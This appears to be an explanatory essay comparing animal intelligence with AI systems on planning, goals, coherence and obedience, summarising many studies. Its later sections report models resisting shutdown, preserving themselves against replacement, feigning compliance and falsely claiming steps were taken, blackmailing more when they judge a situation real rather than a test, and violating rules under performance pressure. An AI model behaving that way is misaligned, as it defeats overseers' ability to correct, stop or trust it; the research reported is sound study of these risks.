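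Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a more moderate position at Davos, where he listed better planning among several improvements that AI still needed. His view fits the evidence better, because models plan very well in some settings and poorly in others.

LeCun's claim is more convincing about the physical world. He told the Davos audience that AI could pass the bar exam and write code, but that there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere in all conditions. But such machines need more than planning. Shakey could have a sound plan and still fail because a wheel slipped. Customers also expect more reliability from a robot than METR expects from an AI agent, which can have a record-breaking time horizon even if it fails half its tasks. Moravec recalled that customers in the 1990s would reject a robot that got stuck in a corner after a month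 of perfect work, and wanted six months between mistakes.

Researchers have also begun to build planners of the kind LeCun wants. Assran and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video. Given a picture of the goal, a robot arm could use the model to choose actions that should achieve it. The arm picked up and moved objects in laboratories where the researchers had collected no training data. People still chose the goal, and the tasks were short, but by LeCun's definition the robot was planning in the physical world.

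### Moravec's forecast for monkeylike planning

Moravec repeatedly changed his predicted date for robots that rehearse their actions. In 1991 he expected them between 2020 and 2030. His example was a robot that simulates cooking beef Stroganoff many times to avoid banging its elbow on a cabinet when it cooks for real. In an encyclopaedia article, *robotics* (Moravec, 2003), he moved the date to 2040. In *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), he wrote that such robots could arrive within about 40 years and would need 10 million MIPS, twice his figure from 2000.

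The computing power arrived early. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip on sale since 2022, can do nearly 1,000 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. If each counts as one instruction, that is about a billion MIPS, or 100 times Moravec's higher figure for a monkey. The comparison is loose, because these operations are simpler and more specialised than the instructions he had in mind. But even if ten of them equalled one of his instructions, a single chip would have ten times the power of his monkeylike robot and roughly match the 100 million MIPS he gave for the human brain in 2000.

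V-JEPA 2 fell within the period Moravec gave in 1991, so his earliest date looks right if moving a few objects counts as monkeylike planning, but too optimistic if the robot has to cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen. If LeCun is right about domestic robots, the condition Moravec set in 2008 for being wrong is close to being met, since machines with the computing power of a brain still lack skills that animals have. He could reasonably ask for more time, because he had always expected the simulators to take thousands of programmers to build.

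Moravec's ordering of the rungs was less accurate than his dates. On the ladder, planning comes after learning from reward, and abstract reasoning comes last. In practice, machines first planned in tiny worlds, then reasoned about mathematics at the highest level while robots were still learning to handle cups. Moravec partly foresaw this in 1991, when he predicted that reasoning programs would develop separately from robots and be "quite superhuman" in about 40 years, and that people would then combine the two. That forecast has held up well, but it depends on treating reasoning and physical skill as separate lines of progress. A system's clumsiness in a kitchen is therefore poor evidence of how well it could plan a break-in to a computer network, which it can carry out entirely by writing text.

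## Forming and keeping goals

Shakey did not choose its goal of moving the boxes, and the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did not choose that problem. But animals seem to choose their own goals, so someone who trusts the animal ladder may expect AI systems to start choosing their own final goals, the highest grade of independence, once they are intelligent enough. Whether that expectation is right depends on how closely intelligence is tied to having goals, forming new ones and pursuing them coherently.

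### Goals without coherence, and coherence without goals

An agent has a goal if it acts because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it currently values. For example, a man walking to the bakery has the goal of getting bread if he would turn back on hearing that the bakery had shut, or on remembering that he already had a loaf at home. Coherence is the degree to which one consistent set of goals explains what an agent does.

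Having goals, forming them and pursuing them coherently can each occur without the others, except that anything that forms a goal also has it for at least a while. Shakey had goals and pursued them coherently but never formed a final goal of its own. Someone who takes up the guitar in January, Italian in March and beekeeping in May, and drops each within weeks, forms goals easily but pursues them incoherently. A thermostat is coherent because everything it does fits the aim of keeping the room at 20 degrees, but it has no goal in the sense above because it predicts nothing about the room. A candle under its sensor will make it turn off the heating even on a freezing night.

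### The outcome devaluation test

In the outcome devaluation test, a rat comes to dislike the food it has been pressing a lever for. The test helps to tell planning from stored values, and it also shows whether the rat was pressing to get the food. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early experiment of this kind by the psychologist Christopher Adams.

Moderately trained rats pressed the lever less once they no longer wanted the food, so they had been pressing to get it. Rats that had kept training long after they mastered the task went on pressing anyway. Overtraining had turned a goal-directed action into a habit. People make much the same mistake when they set out for the shops on a Saturday and end up on the road to work.

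A second test checks whether the animal acts because its action brings the reward. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which the experimenter starts giving the animal food whether or not it presses. An animal that was pressing to get food then presses less.

The amount of training does not by itself determine whether rats act out of habit. Rats form habits sooner if the reward comes at unpredictable intervals, which weakens the link between each press and the food. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats formed a habit within six sessions when the appearance of the lever signalled the start of each trial. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol still pressed less if they had just drunk some, even after at least 100 sessions.

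A single rat can even act out of habit and pursue a goal at the same time. In the study *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing the lever after the food had lost its value but went to the food tray less often. The habit also doesn't seem to erase the goal. Smith and Graybiel cite experiments in which disabling part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, made habitual actions sensitive to the reward's value again.

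Rats, too, may have to learn what to want. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, who trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food and then made some of them hungry. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

Other mammals pass the devaluation test. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that briefly trained mice press less for a flavour they have just had plenty of. *The drive to strive* describes macaques choosing objects by the current value of the food each one leads to. Humans usually pass too, but *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* reports that some people with persistent psychosis did not adjust their actions properly, even though they rated the spoiled reward lower and remembered which action produced it.

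Insects pass a related test. In *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, Mizunami (2021) describes experiments in which thirsty crickets smelled an odour just before getting water. After the crickets later drank until they were full, those given four training trials no longer preferred the odour, but those given four trials a day for three days still went to it. Twelve trials in a single day did not have the full effect, so the spacing of the trials mattered as well as the number. Honeybees and fruit flies also respond less to an odour once the reward has lost its value.

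The cricket experiment shows that an insect's response to a smell can depend on what the smell predicts and on whether the insect still wants it, so the ladder's lowest animals have part of what it takes to have a goal. It doesn't show that crickets choose actions for their results, because they did nothing to earn the water. A rat can lose the goal behind an action through practice without becoming any less intelligent.

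### Orthogonality and instrumental goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve many different goals. For example, a chess program can play to lose as skilfully as it plays to win if its programmer reverses the sign of the score it tries to maximise. If Bostrom is right, nobody can infer a system's final goals from its rung on the intelligence ladder.

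The main objection comes from philosophers who think that some things are objectively worth pursuing. They argue that a being intelligent enough to understand this would start to pursue those things, so great intelligence would rule out pointless or cruel goals. Their argument requires both that there are objective truths about value and that nobody could fully grasp them without being moved to act on them. The second claim is doubtful, since people often know what they ought to do and don't do it. A more practical limit of the thesis is that it only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The goals that training is likely to produce could still vary with intelligence.

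Bostrom's other argument partly restores the link between intelligence and behaviour. Staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources are subgoals that help achieve nearly any final goal. For example, a machine built to make paperclips will make none if somebody switches it off and few if somebody changes its goal. A more intelligent machine is more likely to work this out. This is probably the best argument for the ladder's second premise, because it gives a reason why intelligent systems with quite different goals might all resist control.

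Critics reply that this argument assumes an agent that pursues one goal consistently, far into the future and at the expense of almost everything else. A system whose goal is to translate a letter by five o'clock gains nothing from owning a factory, and fighting its operators would mainly delay the translation. A system whose aims change by the hour wouldn't protect any of them for long. Defenders can answer that moderate consistency is enough, because even though people are inconsistent, most avoid death and like to have savings.

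### Drives from evolution and drives from training

In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a reason not to expect animal goals in AI. Natural selection gave animals strong drives for self-preservation, power, status and reproduction. Developers instead train language models to imitate human text, then reward them for solving problems, and increasingly select the versions that keep users coming back. Karpathy thinks this produces an urge to guess what a task rewards and a craving for "an upvote from the average user". On this view, a model could far exceed a chimpanzee in ability without acquiring a chimpanzee's drive for status.

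One reply is that training for success on long tasks may itself create drives. An agent that is rewarded only for finishing a week-long project does better if it avoids interruptions, protects its files and secures enough computing time. Training could strengthen these habits without any developer intending it, much as natural selection led squirrels to bury nuts. Commenters on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an online critique, point out that AI companies explicitly want systems that can keep working towards a goal for longer. Models also learn from text written by people, who do have animal drives.

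So far this reply is more a prediction than a finding, but models do seem to acquire some preferences that nobody planned. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a choice between tasks and had them start on whichever they chose. The models chose the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The gap was wider among more capable models. Companies that sell AI for tedious work are unlikely to have intended this.

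The models also preferred questions that invited the sort of musing they produce when free to write anything. They may simply like what is familiar, because the researchers created the questions by working backwards from such writing. The researchers also had no access to versions of the models from before their final training, so they couldn't tell where any of the preferences came from. Preferences such as an aversion to alphabetical order are also very different from a drive for power.

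### Sohl-Dickstein's survey

People who fear that a machine will take over the world to serve one goal usually assume that it would be extremely coherent. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein challenged this assumption in an essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, proposing that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. He tested the idea by surveying scientists he knew. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five judges ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell the judges his hypothesis.

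Within each group of living creatures, organisations and AI models, the entries ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The pattern was less consistent across groups. For example, the judges considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The judges mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been ranking the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein explained coherence to them in several ways, including how well a single fixed goal explains behaviour and how far the behaviour avoids undermining itself. Simple things do well by both measures because they do so little. He also suggested that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so, because people understand fewer of the crow's actions.

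The choice of famous organisations is another problem, because an organisation can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and one that is neither will rarely come to mind. Cleverness and coherence could therefore look opposed among famous organisations even if they are unrelated among organisations in general.

Lower coherence would not necessarily make a system less dangerous, either. Humans may be less coherent than ants, for example, but they can do far more. Sohl-Dickstein himself treated an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that share falls from 80 to 40 per cent, effectiveness still rises fivefold.

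### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has bias, while one that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow has variance. The team usually ran a model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its error in the same way:

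Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues compare bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance to being a "hot mess".

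The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on academic questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Since hard questions take longer and could have explained this, the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer half had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for most of them. Reasoning that is longer than usual for a question may therefore be a sign that the model has lost track of the task.

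Averaging ten attempts also cuts variance to about a tenth, but this helps little once an agent has made a damaging mistake, such as deleting the wrong file.

Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and slightly higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

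Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they describe an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing. A more capable model would learn the wrong goal more accurately and pursue it more reliably, so bias could come to dominate its errors.

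### A large share of a small error

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a high variance share is weak evidence about how dangerous a model is. A model that hardly ever makes a mistake can have a very high share, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The method also needs tasks with known right answers, so it could easily miss a model that answers correctly while hiding a goal. A "Hot Mess" co-author replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name for the consistency of errors across repeated attempts, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence.

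Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with the formula. On multiple-choice questions, if a model's most common answer is right, the formula counts all of its error as variance. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine therefore gets the maximum score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer that often gets 0.125.

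Over a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 40 | 10 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 10, with 3 slips in ten | 10, with 2 slips in ten |
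| Questions it always gets right | 50 | 80 |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 430 | 120 |
| Error-incoherence | 7% | 17% |

The larger model changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high because most of its consistent mistakes are gone.

Graham and colleagues then measured inconsistency in four other ways, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families. That seriously weakens the claim that larger models are less coherent. The finding about long reasoning holds up better, because error-incoherence rises on the questions models reason about longest, even though their lower accuracy on those questions should by itself reduce it.

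### Preferences that become more consistent

Another test of coherence is whether a model's choices fit a single ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from getting a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. A model has a preference cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The models' rate of cycles fell steeply as they became more capable, to under 1 per cent for the largest.

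The team then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and fitted these to the choices:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The predicted probability of choosing one outcome over another is 50 per cent when their average utilities are equal, and rises to 84 per cent when its average is higher by the combined spread in the denominator. The formula predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

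Larger models were more averse to having their preferences changed, as Bostrom's instrumental-goals argument predicts. But they also tended to place less value on outcomes that gave them coercive power, and their liking for other kinds of power didn't change with size. Larger models also had more similar preferences, probably because they learn from overlapping data. Goals and capability are therefore not independent among today's models, although Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for this.

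Mazeika and colleagues only asked models what they would prefer. Wang and colleagues had models act on their choices, and more capable models again had fewer cycles when choosing between questions (a correlation of −0.67). Some weak models had mostly chosen whichever option was in a certain position. Without these models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions. For work tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

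A model's choices may also look consistent until researchers vary the options. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same alternatives. A consistent chooser should never pick a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41 per cent of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54 per cent. With reasoning switched on, they reached 59 and 74 per cent respectively. The standard is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Consistency did not improve steadily with model size.

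Other studies from 2026 agree that a model can have few cycles in its choices without having one stable set of goals. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models choosing between investments had almost no cycles, but adding a third option could change how they compared the first two. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a single ranking with random noise could not explain the choices of any model tested. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model's deployment setting changes how it ranks countries.

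A model may also rank outcomes consistently without working harder for those it ranks high. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models, and these correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which winning would fund an outcome they had ranked high or low. AI judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Urging the models to do their best produced the better work 76.8 per cent of the time, so they had room to improve.

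A rat that stops pressing a lever when its food loses value shows that the value was guiding its action. These models ranked outcomes consistently, but the quality of their work did not follow that ranking. They may not have believed that a sponsor would pay, though clearly harmful causes did make their work worse.

### Whether the two lines of evidence conflict

Findings about how consistently a model ranks outcomes mostly don't conflict with findings about its errors on long tasks, because they measure different things. A tired chess player can want to win every game and still blunder at random. Similarly, a model could rank outcomes consistently and still make scattered errors on a long task.

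| What researchers measured | Study | Trend in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' impressions of coherence | Sohl-Dickstein | Less coherent |
| Share of error due to variance | Hägele and colleagues | Mixed |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | Graham and colleagues | More coherent |
| Preference cycles | Mazeika and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | More coherent, less clearly for work tasks |
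| Preferring better versions of an outcome | Ajayi and colleagues | No steady trend |

They do conflict over Sohl-Dickstein's broader claim that more intelligent agents are less coherent. The better measurements now suggest that more intelligent language models are more coherent on short questions and simple choices. Coherence matters most to the instrumental-goals argument on long tasks, where the evidence of scattered failures is also strongest. However, that evidence comes from 2025 models, and developers have since built agents that can finish a week's work, which they could hardly do if they kept losing track of the goal.

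Training can also change a model's coherence while leaving its capability alone. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and counted how many incompatible positions they took. Leading models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 trained further on insecure code averaged about 2.4, though it had also become worse at arithmetic.

Another version was trained on innocuous facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?", so its answers about itself are weak evidence of a stable, alarming character. This model scored 95 per cent on the arithmetic problems, against 94 per cent for the original, so that test would not have revealed the change.

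## Disobedience in animals and in AI systems

A system can have goals of its own and still do as it is told. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a dog that picked up something disgusting on a walk and dropped it when asked. The dog prefers to eat the thing if left alone, but prefers to drop it when asked. Another dog might be just as clever, like rubbish just as much, and understand the request, but eat it anyway.

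The two dogs are equally able to disobey but differ in their propensity to do so. Both understand the order, as any animal must before it can disobey. The ladder's forecast is right only if animals and AI systems that understand their orders also disobey more as they become more capable.

### What counts as disobedience

An order can go unheeded for several reasons, most of which are not disobedience.

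| Reason | A dog told to sit | An AI agent told to stop work | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did not understand | It knows the word only in the kitchen | It takes a warning about its budget for a deadline | Reword the order |
| It could not comply | Its hip hurts | It has no working way to stop | Make complying easy |
| It followed another instruction | Someone else is calling it | Its first orders were to finish whatever happens | Say which order comes first |
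| It disobeyed | It would rather chase a squirrel | It carries on, knowing that the order to stop comes first | See whether it still refuses after the other checks |

Conflicting instructions are the biggest problem in tests of AI, because nearly every agent already has a task when somebody tells it to stop. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models were working through maths problems when they learned that continuing would lead to their shutdown. Some found a way to keep answering questions. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. In the original experiment, however, firmer orders reduced most models' resistance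 without eliminating it, so confusion may not fully explain it.

Another way to separate the reasons is to vary who suggests the misconduct. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes scenarios with two versions. In one, the agent has direct orders to reach a performance target. In the other, it is only under pressure to do well, so breaking a rule is its own idea. Violation rates across 12 models ranged from 0 to 62.8 per cent, and most were 25 per cent or higher. Some models later judged their own actions unethical, so they could recognise the problem when someone pointed it out, though perhaps they had not considered it while working.

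A model that picks the worst option may be following instructions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 chose misaligned answers to a set of questions less than 1 per cent of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when instructed to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. The model was obeying in the second case, and its answers there show that it was able to identify the misaligned answers it avoided in the first.

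### Wolves that persist and dogs that look back

Researchers have often tested dogs and wolves by teaching them to get food out of a container, then fixing it shut so that it can't be opened. Dogs tend to look round at a nearby person, while wolves keep trying to open it. This can look like deference in dogs and independence in wolves, and some researchers think dogs evolved the habit of looking at people during domestication.

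*The role of domestication and experience in 'looking back' towards humans* offers a simpler explanation: wolves persisted longer than dogs at a puzzle, and this largely accounted for their looking back less. The study compared 15 wolves with 14 mixed-breed dogs, all raised and kept in the same way by a research centre. The wolves took longer to look at a person, and looked less often and more briefly. But both wolves and dogs mostly looked round when they were giving up on the puzzle, and the wolves gave up later. Dogs that had more experience of people helping them did not look back more. The wolves were also older on average (1.9 years against 1.0), which may have contributed to the difference.

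If dogs gave up earlier than wolves only because they expected help, the difference should disappear when no person is there. Rao, Bernasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task*, gave dogs and wolves two impossible puzzles with nobody present and found that they still differed in persistence. Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020), in *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?*, likewise argue that researchers may have read too much into dogs looking back at people.

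Dogs do ask people for things, though. *Disentangling help-seeking and giving up* (Hirschi, Mazzini and Riemer, 2022) cites experiments in which dogs adjusted their signals to whether the person was paying attention, which suggests that not every look at a person is a sign of giving up. The impossible puzzle is a poor way to tell whether a dog is asking for help or has given up.

Comparing dog breeds makes it easier to hold ability constant. *Wolf-like or dog-like?* tested Czechoslovakian wolfdogs, German shepherds and Labradors. All three learned the solvable version of the task equally fast and seemed equally keen on the food, but they approached the problem differently. Fourteen of the 17 wolfdogs never looked at a person during the solvable trials, unlike the other two breeds, and the wolfdogs spent more time working physically at the apparatus in the unsolvable version.

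A wolf's independence also doesn't seem to come from weaker self-control. Early studies concluded that dogs had more self-control because wolves struggled and bit when people held them back from food. According to *Dogs and wolves do not differ in their inhibitory control abilities*, the wolves may simply have disliked being held, and a set of tests designed to measure inhibition without involving people did not confirm the dogs' advantage. This matters for the ladder because someone watching the wolves struggle would have concluded that they lacked an ability, when they may only have differed in temperament.

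None of these animals received an order, so the experiments are about independence rather than disobedience, but they show how easily people can mistake one for the other.

### Trainable breeds and guide dogs

People often call a dog breed intelligent because it is easy to train. It is hard to say whether trainable breeds are also good at solving problems alone. Junttila, Valros and colleagues (2022) note in *Breed differences in social cognition, inhibitory control, and spatial problem-solving ability* that earlier studies mostly compared whole groups of breeds and often contradicted one another.

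Upbringing is one reason the relationship between obedience and problem-solving in dogs is unclear. *Impact of Training Discipline and Experience on Inhibitory Control and Cognitive Performance* reviews evidence that herding breeds look to their owners for help more than gundogs do, but that experience can outweigh such differences. Dogs with advanced training for work or sport have also done better on problem-solving tests than dogs that knew only basic obedience. If training improves both obedience and problem-solving, the two will be correlated among pets with different amounts of training, even if neither improves the other. AI benchmarks present a similar problem, because a well-funded laboratory can raise scores on unrelated tests at once.

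Training may also teach less than it appears to. Trainers who practise "wait" and "leave it" with a dog often hope to give it general self-control. *Training Does Not Uniformly Increase Canine Self-Control* casts doubt on this, partly because of an experiment by Emily Bray and colleagues in which dogs' results on three tests of self-control did not correlate. A dog may leave a biscuit alone in class and steal a sandwich at home that afternoon, even though its intelligence has not changed.

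Guide dogs learn to refuse some orders. If a blind handler hasn't noticed a car and tells the dog to go forward, a trained dog stays where it is. Trainers call this "intelligent disobedience", but it is closer to following a conflicting instruction, since the trainer has taught the dog that avoiding traffic takes priority over the handler's command. The dog could learn this through rewards, as Lind's rabbit learned to value a click, without imagining the accident. It does need to recognise both the command and the danger, so refusing takes more skill than plain obedience, and the most carefully trained dogs do it most reliably.

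### The chimpanzee that stored stones

The best single case for the ladder may be Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden who seemed to plan and to defy people at once. In 1997 zookeepers noticed that he was throwing an unusual number of stones at visitors. They found five piles of stones on the shore of his island facing the public. A keeper then hid and watched him take stones out of the moat and pile them up, hours before he threw them. The next year he began breaking pieces off the concrete to add to the piles. He was calm while he gathered stones and agitated while he threw them, so he was probably not gathering them out of anger.

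*Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) describes how Santino's throwing began at the start of the 2010 season. Three times, Santino made his usual aggressive display, the guide moved the visitors back, and Santino gave up. When the group returned 190 minutes later, he walked towards them quietly with two pieces of concrete in his hand, stopped to bite an apple he had picked out of the water, and threw from close range.

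The next day two more displays failed in the same way. After the visitors had left, he carried hay out from his indoor enclosure and heaped it over a projectile near where they stood. He later hid others behind logs and a rock, and came to prefer hiding them.

Osvath and Karvonen argue that the chimpanzee was preparing for something new rather than repeating what had worked, because visitors had never stood within easy reach of a hidden pile. Parts of his behavior have simpler explanations, though. He could have learned from five failed displays that displaying makes people back away, and stopped without imagining anyone's thoughts. Nobody recorded how he made his first stone piles in 1997, so he may have begun them for some other reason. Osvath and Karvonen reply that association alone can't explain foresight in chimpanzees, and cite experiments on saving tools. Lind's simulated animal,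 which has no foresight, has since reproduced much of what such experiments found.

The evidence is also limited to one animal, Santino, who had grown up in captivity and was the only male in his group. The observer couldn't see the whole island, and Santino did anything with projectiles on only two of 114 days in the main season. It would have been unethical to collect more data by letting him throw freely at unsuspecting visitors.

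Even read generously, Santino's case supports less of the ladder than it seems to. Nobody had given him an order he could understand, so he acted against his keepers' wishes but didn't disobey them. Nor did planning produce his hostility, since male chimpanzees commonly make aggressive displays without preparing for them. Planning did make his aggression more effective, which is a good reason to worry about a planner that is hostile, but his case is weak evidence that planners tend to be hostile.

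### The same scenarios for many AI models

Researchers can repeat one scenario hundreds of times and give it to every AI model. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from six developers on 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown, hand its work to a replacement, or report its own mistake. Self-preservation here means only that the agent acts to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. *SurvAIval* makes no claim about the agent's intentions.

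Agents did this in 26.4 per cent of episodes. In 70 per cent of those cases, or about 18 per cent of all episodes, the person did not get the outcome they needed. The rate varied widely with the situation and reached 69 per cent when the decision was about giving up access or computing power. Threatening the agent with a restriction instead of deletion halved the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome, from 24 to 12 per cent. In 43 per cent of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but had never taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken.

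Some of this is not disobedience, because the person often left the decision to the agent. The researchers also counted cases where the agent argued openly or handed the decision back, but an employee who argues against being replaced and then trains the successor is not disobeying.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used plainer orders. It inserted a request to stop at different points in recorded work sessions and tested whether the model stopped. In the main experiment, the model could check whether the request came from its operator. Seven models, 150 sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions for it gave 63,000 tests. The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of software repairs, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent in sessions with real developers.

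Biyani and colleagues also tested cases where the model could not check the request, and cases where the request was a fake hidden in the data the model was reading. In the fake cases, the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, request could be checked | Did not stop, request could not be checked | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
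| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 looks perfectly obedient in the first column and defiant in the second. The columns differ in whether the model could find out who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks good in both columns but would stop for nearly anyone. A test that counts only refusals would rank Gemini 3.1 Pro above Fable 5, much as a careless examiner might prefer a guide dog that always goes forward on command.

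Some failures to stop were not disobedience either. In the sessions with real developers, 18.5 per cent of the responses that Biyani and colleagues counted as non-compliant came from models that agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. Kimi K3 was warned that its budget was nearly gone and ordered to terminate, and it took this as a reason to finish quickly. But in the same sessions, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. In about a quarter of all the non-compliant responses, the model explained that it was putting the task first. An AI system sorted these explanations into categories, and a model's stated reason may not be its real one. Still, openly ranking a verified order below the task is about the closest thing to plain disobedience in these tests.

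Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation in 64 per cent of episodes in *SurvAIval*, the highest rate of the 15 models. In another test, it ignored only about 1 per cent of verifiable stop requests. These figures do not conflict, because the tests measure different things. But the model had the same abilities in both, and anyone who had seen only one result would have badly misjudged its behaviour in the other test.

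Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being evaluated. Biyani and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using sessions with real developers, which outside judges found harder to recognise as tests. Those sessions did not have the highest rate of resistance, which is mildly reassuring.

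### Capability, developer and release date

Several comparisons support the fear that more capable models are harder to control. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable models resisted shutdown in most runs before the researchers clarified the instructions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing that, within Anthropic's Claude 4 family, the larger Opus 4 was more prone than Sonnet 4 to harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model takes over partway through a series of misaligned actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided continuing them about 76 per cent of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 about 91 per cent.

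This might happen because a stronger agent is better at noticing that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, as the instrumental-goals argument predicts. A weaker agent may also look safe only because it fails at what it attempts, as perhaps happens on the AgentHarm benchmark.

Capability may change the kind of misconduct as well as the amount. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports misbehaviour rates from 22 to 98 per cent, and both a model's family and its capability were related to how it misbehaved. More capable models still misbehaved, but in a different way. The DeepSeek and Qwen families, which are not the strongest on the market, had some of the highest rates.

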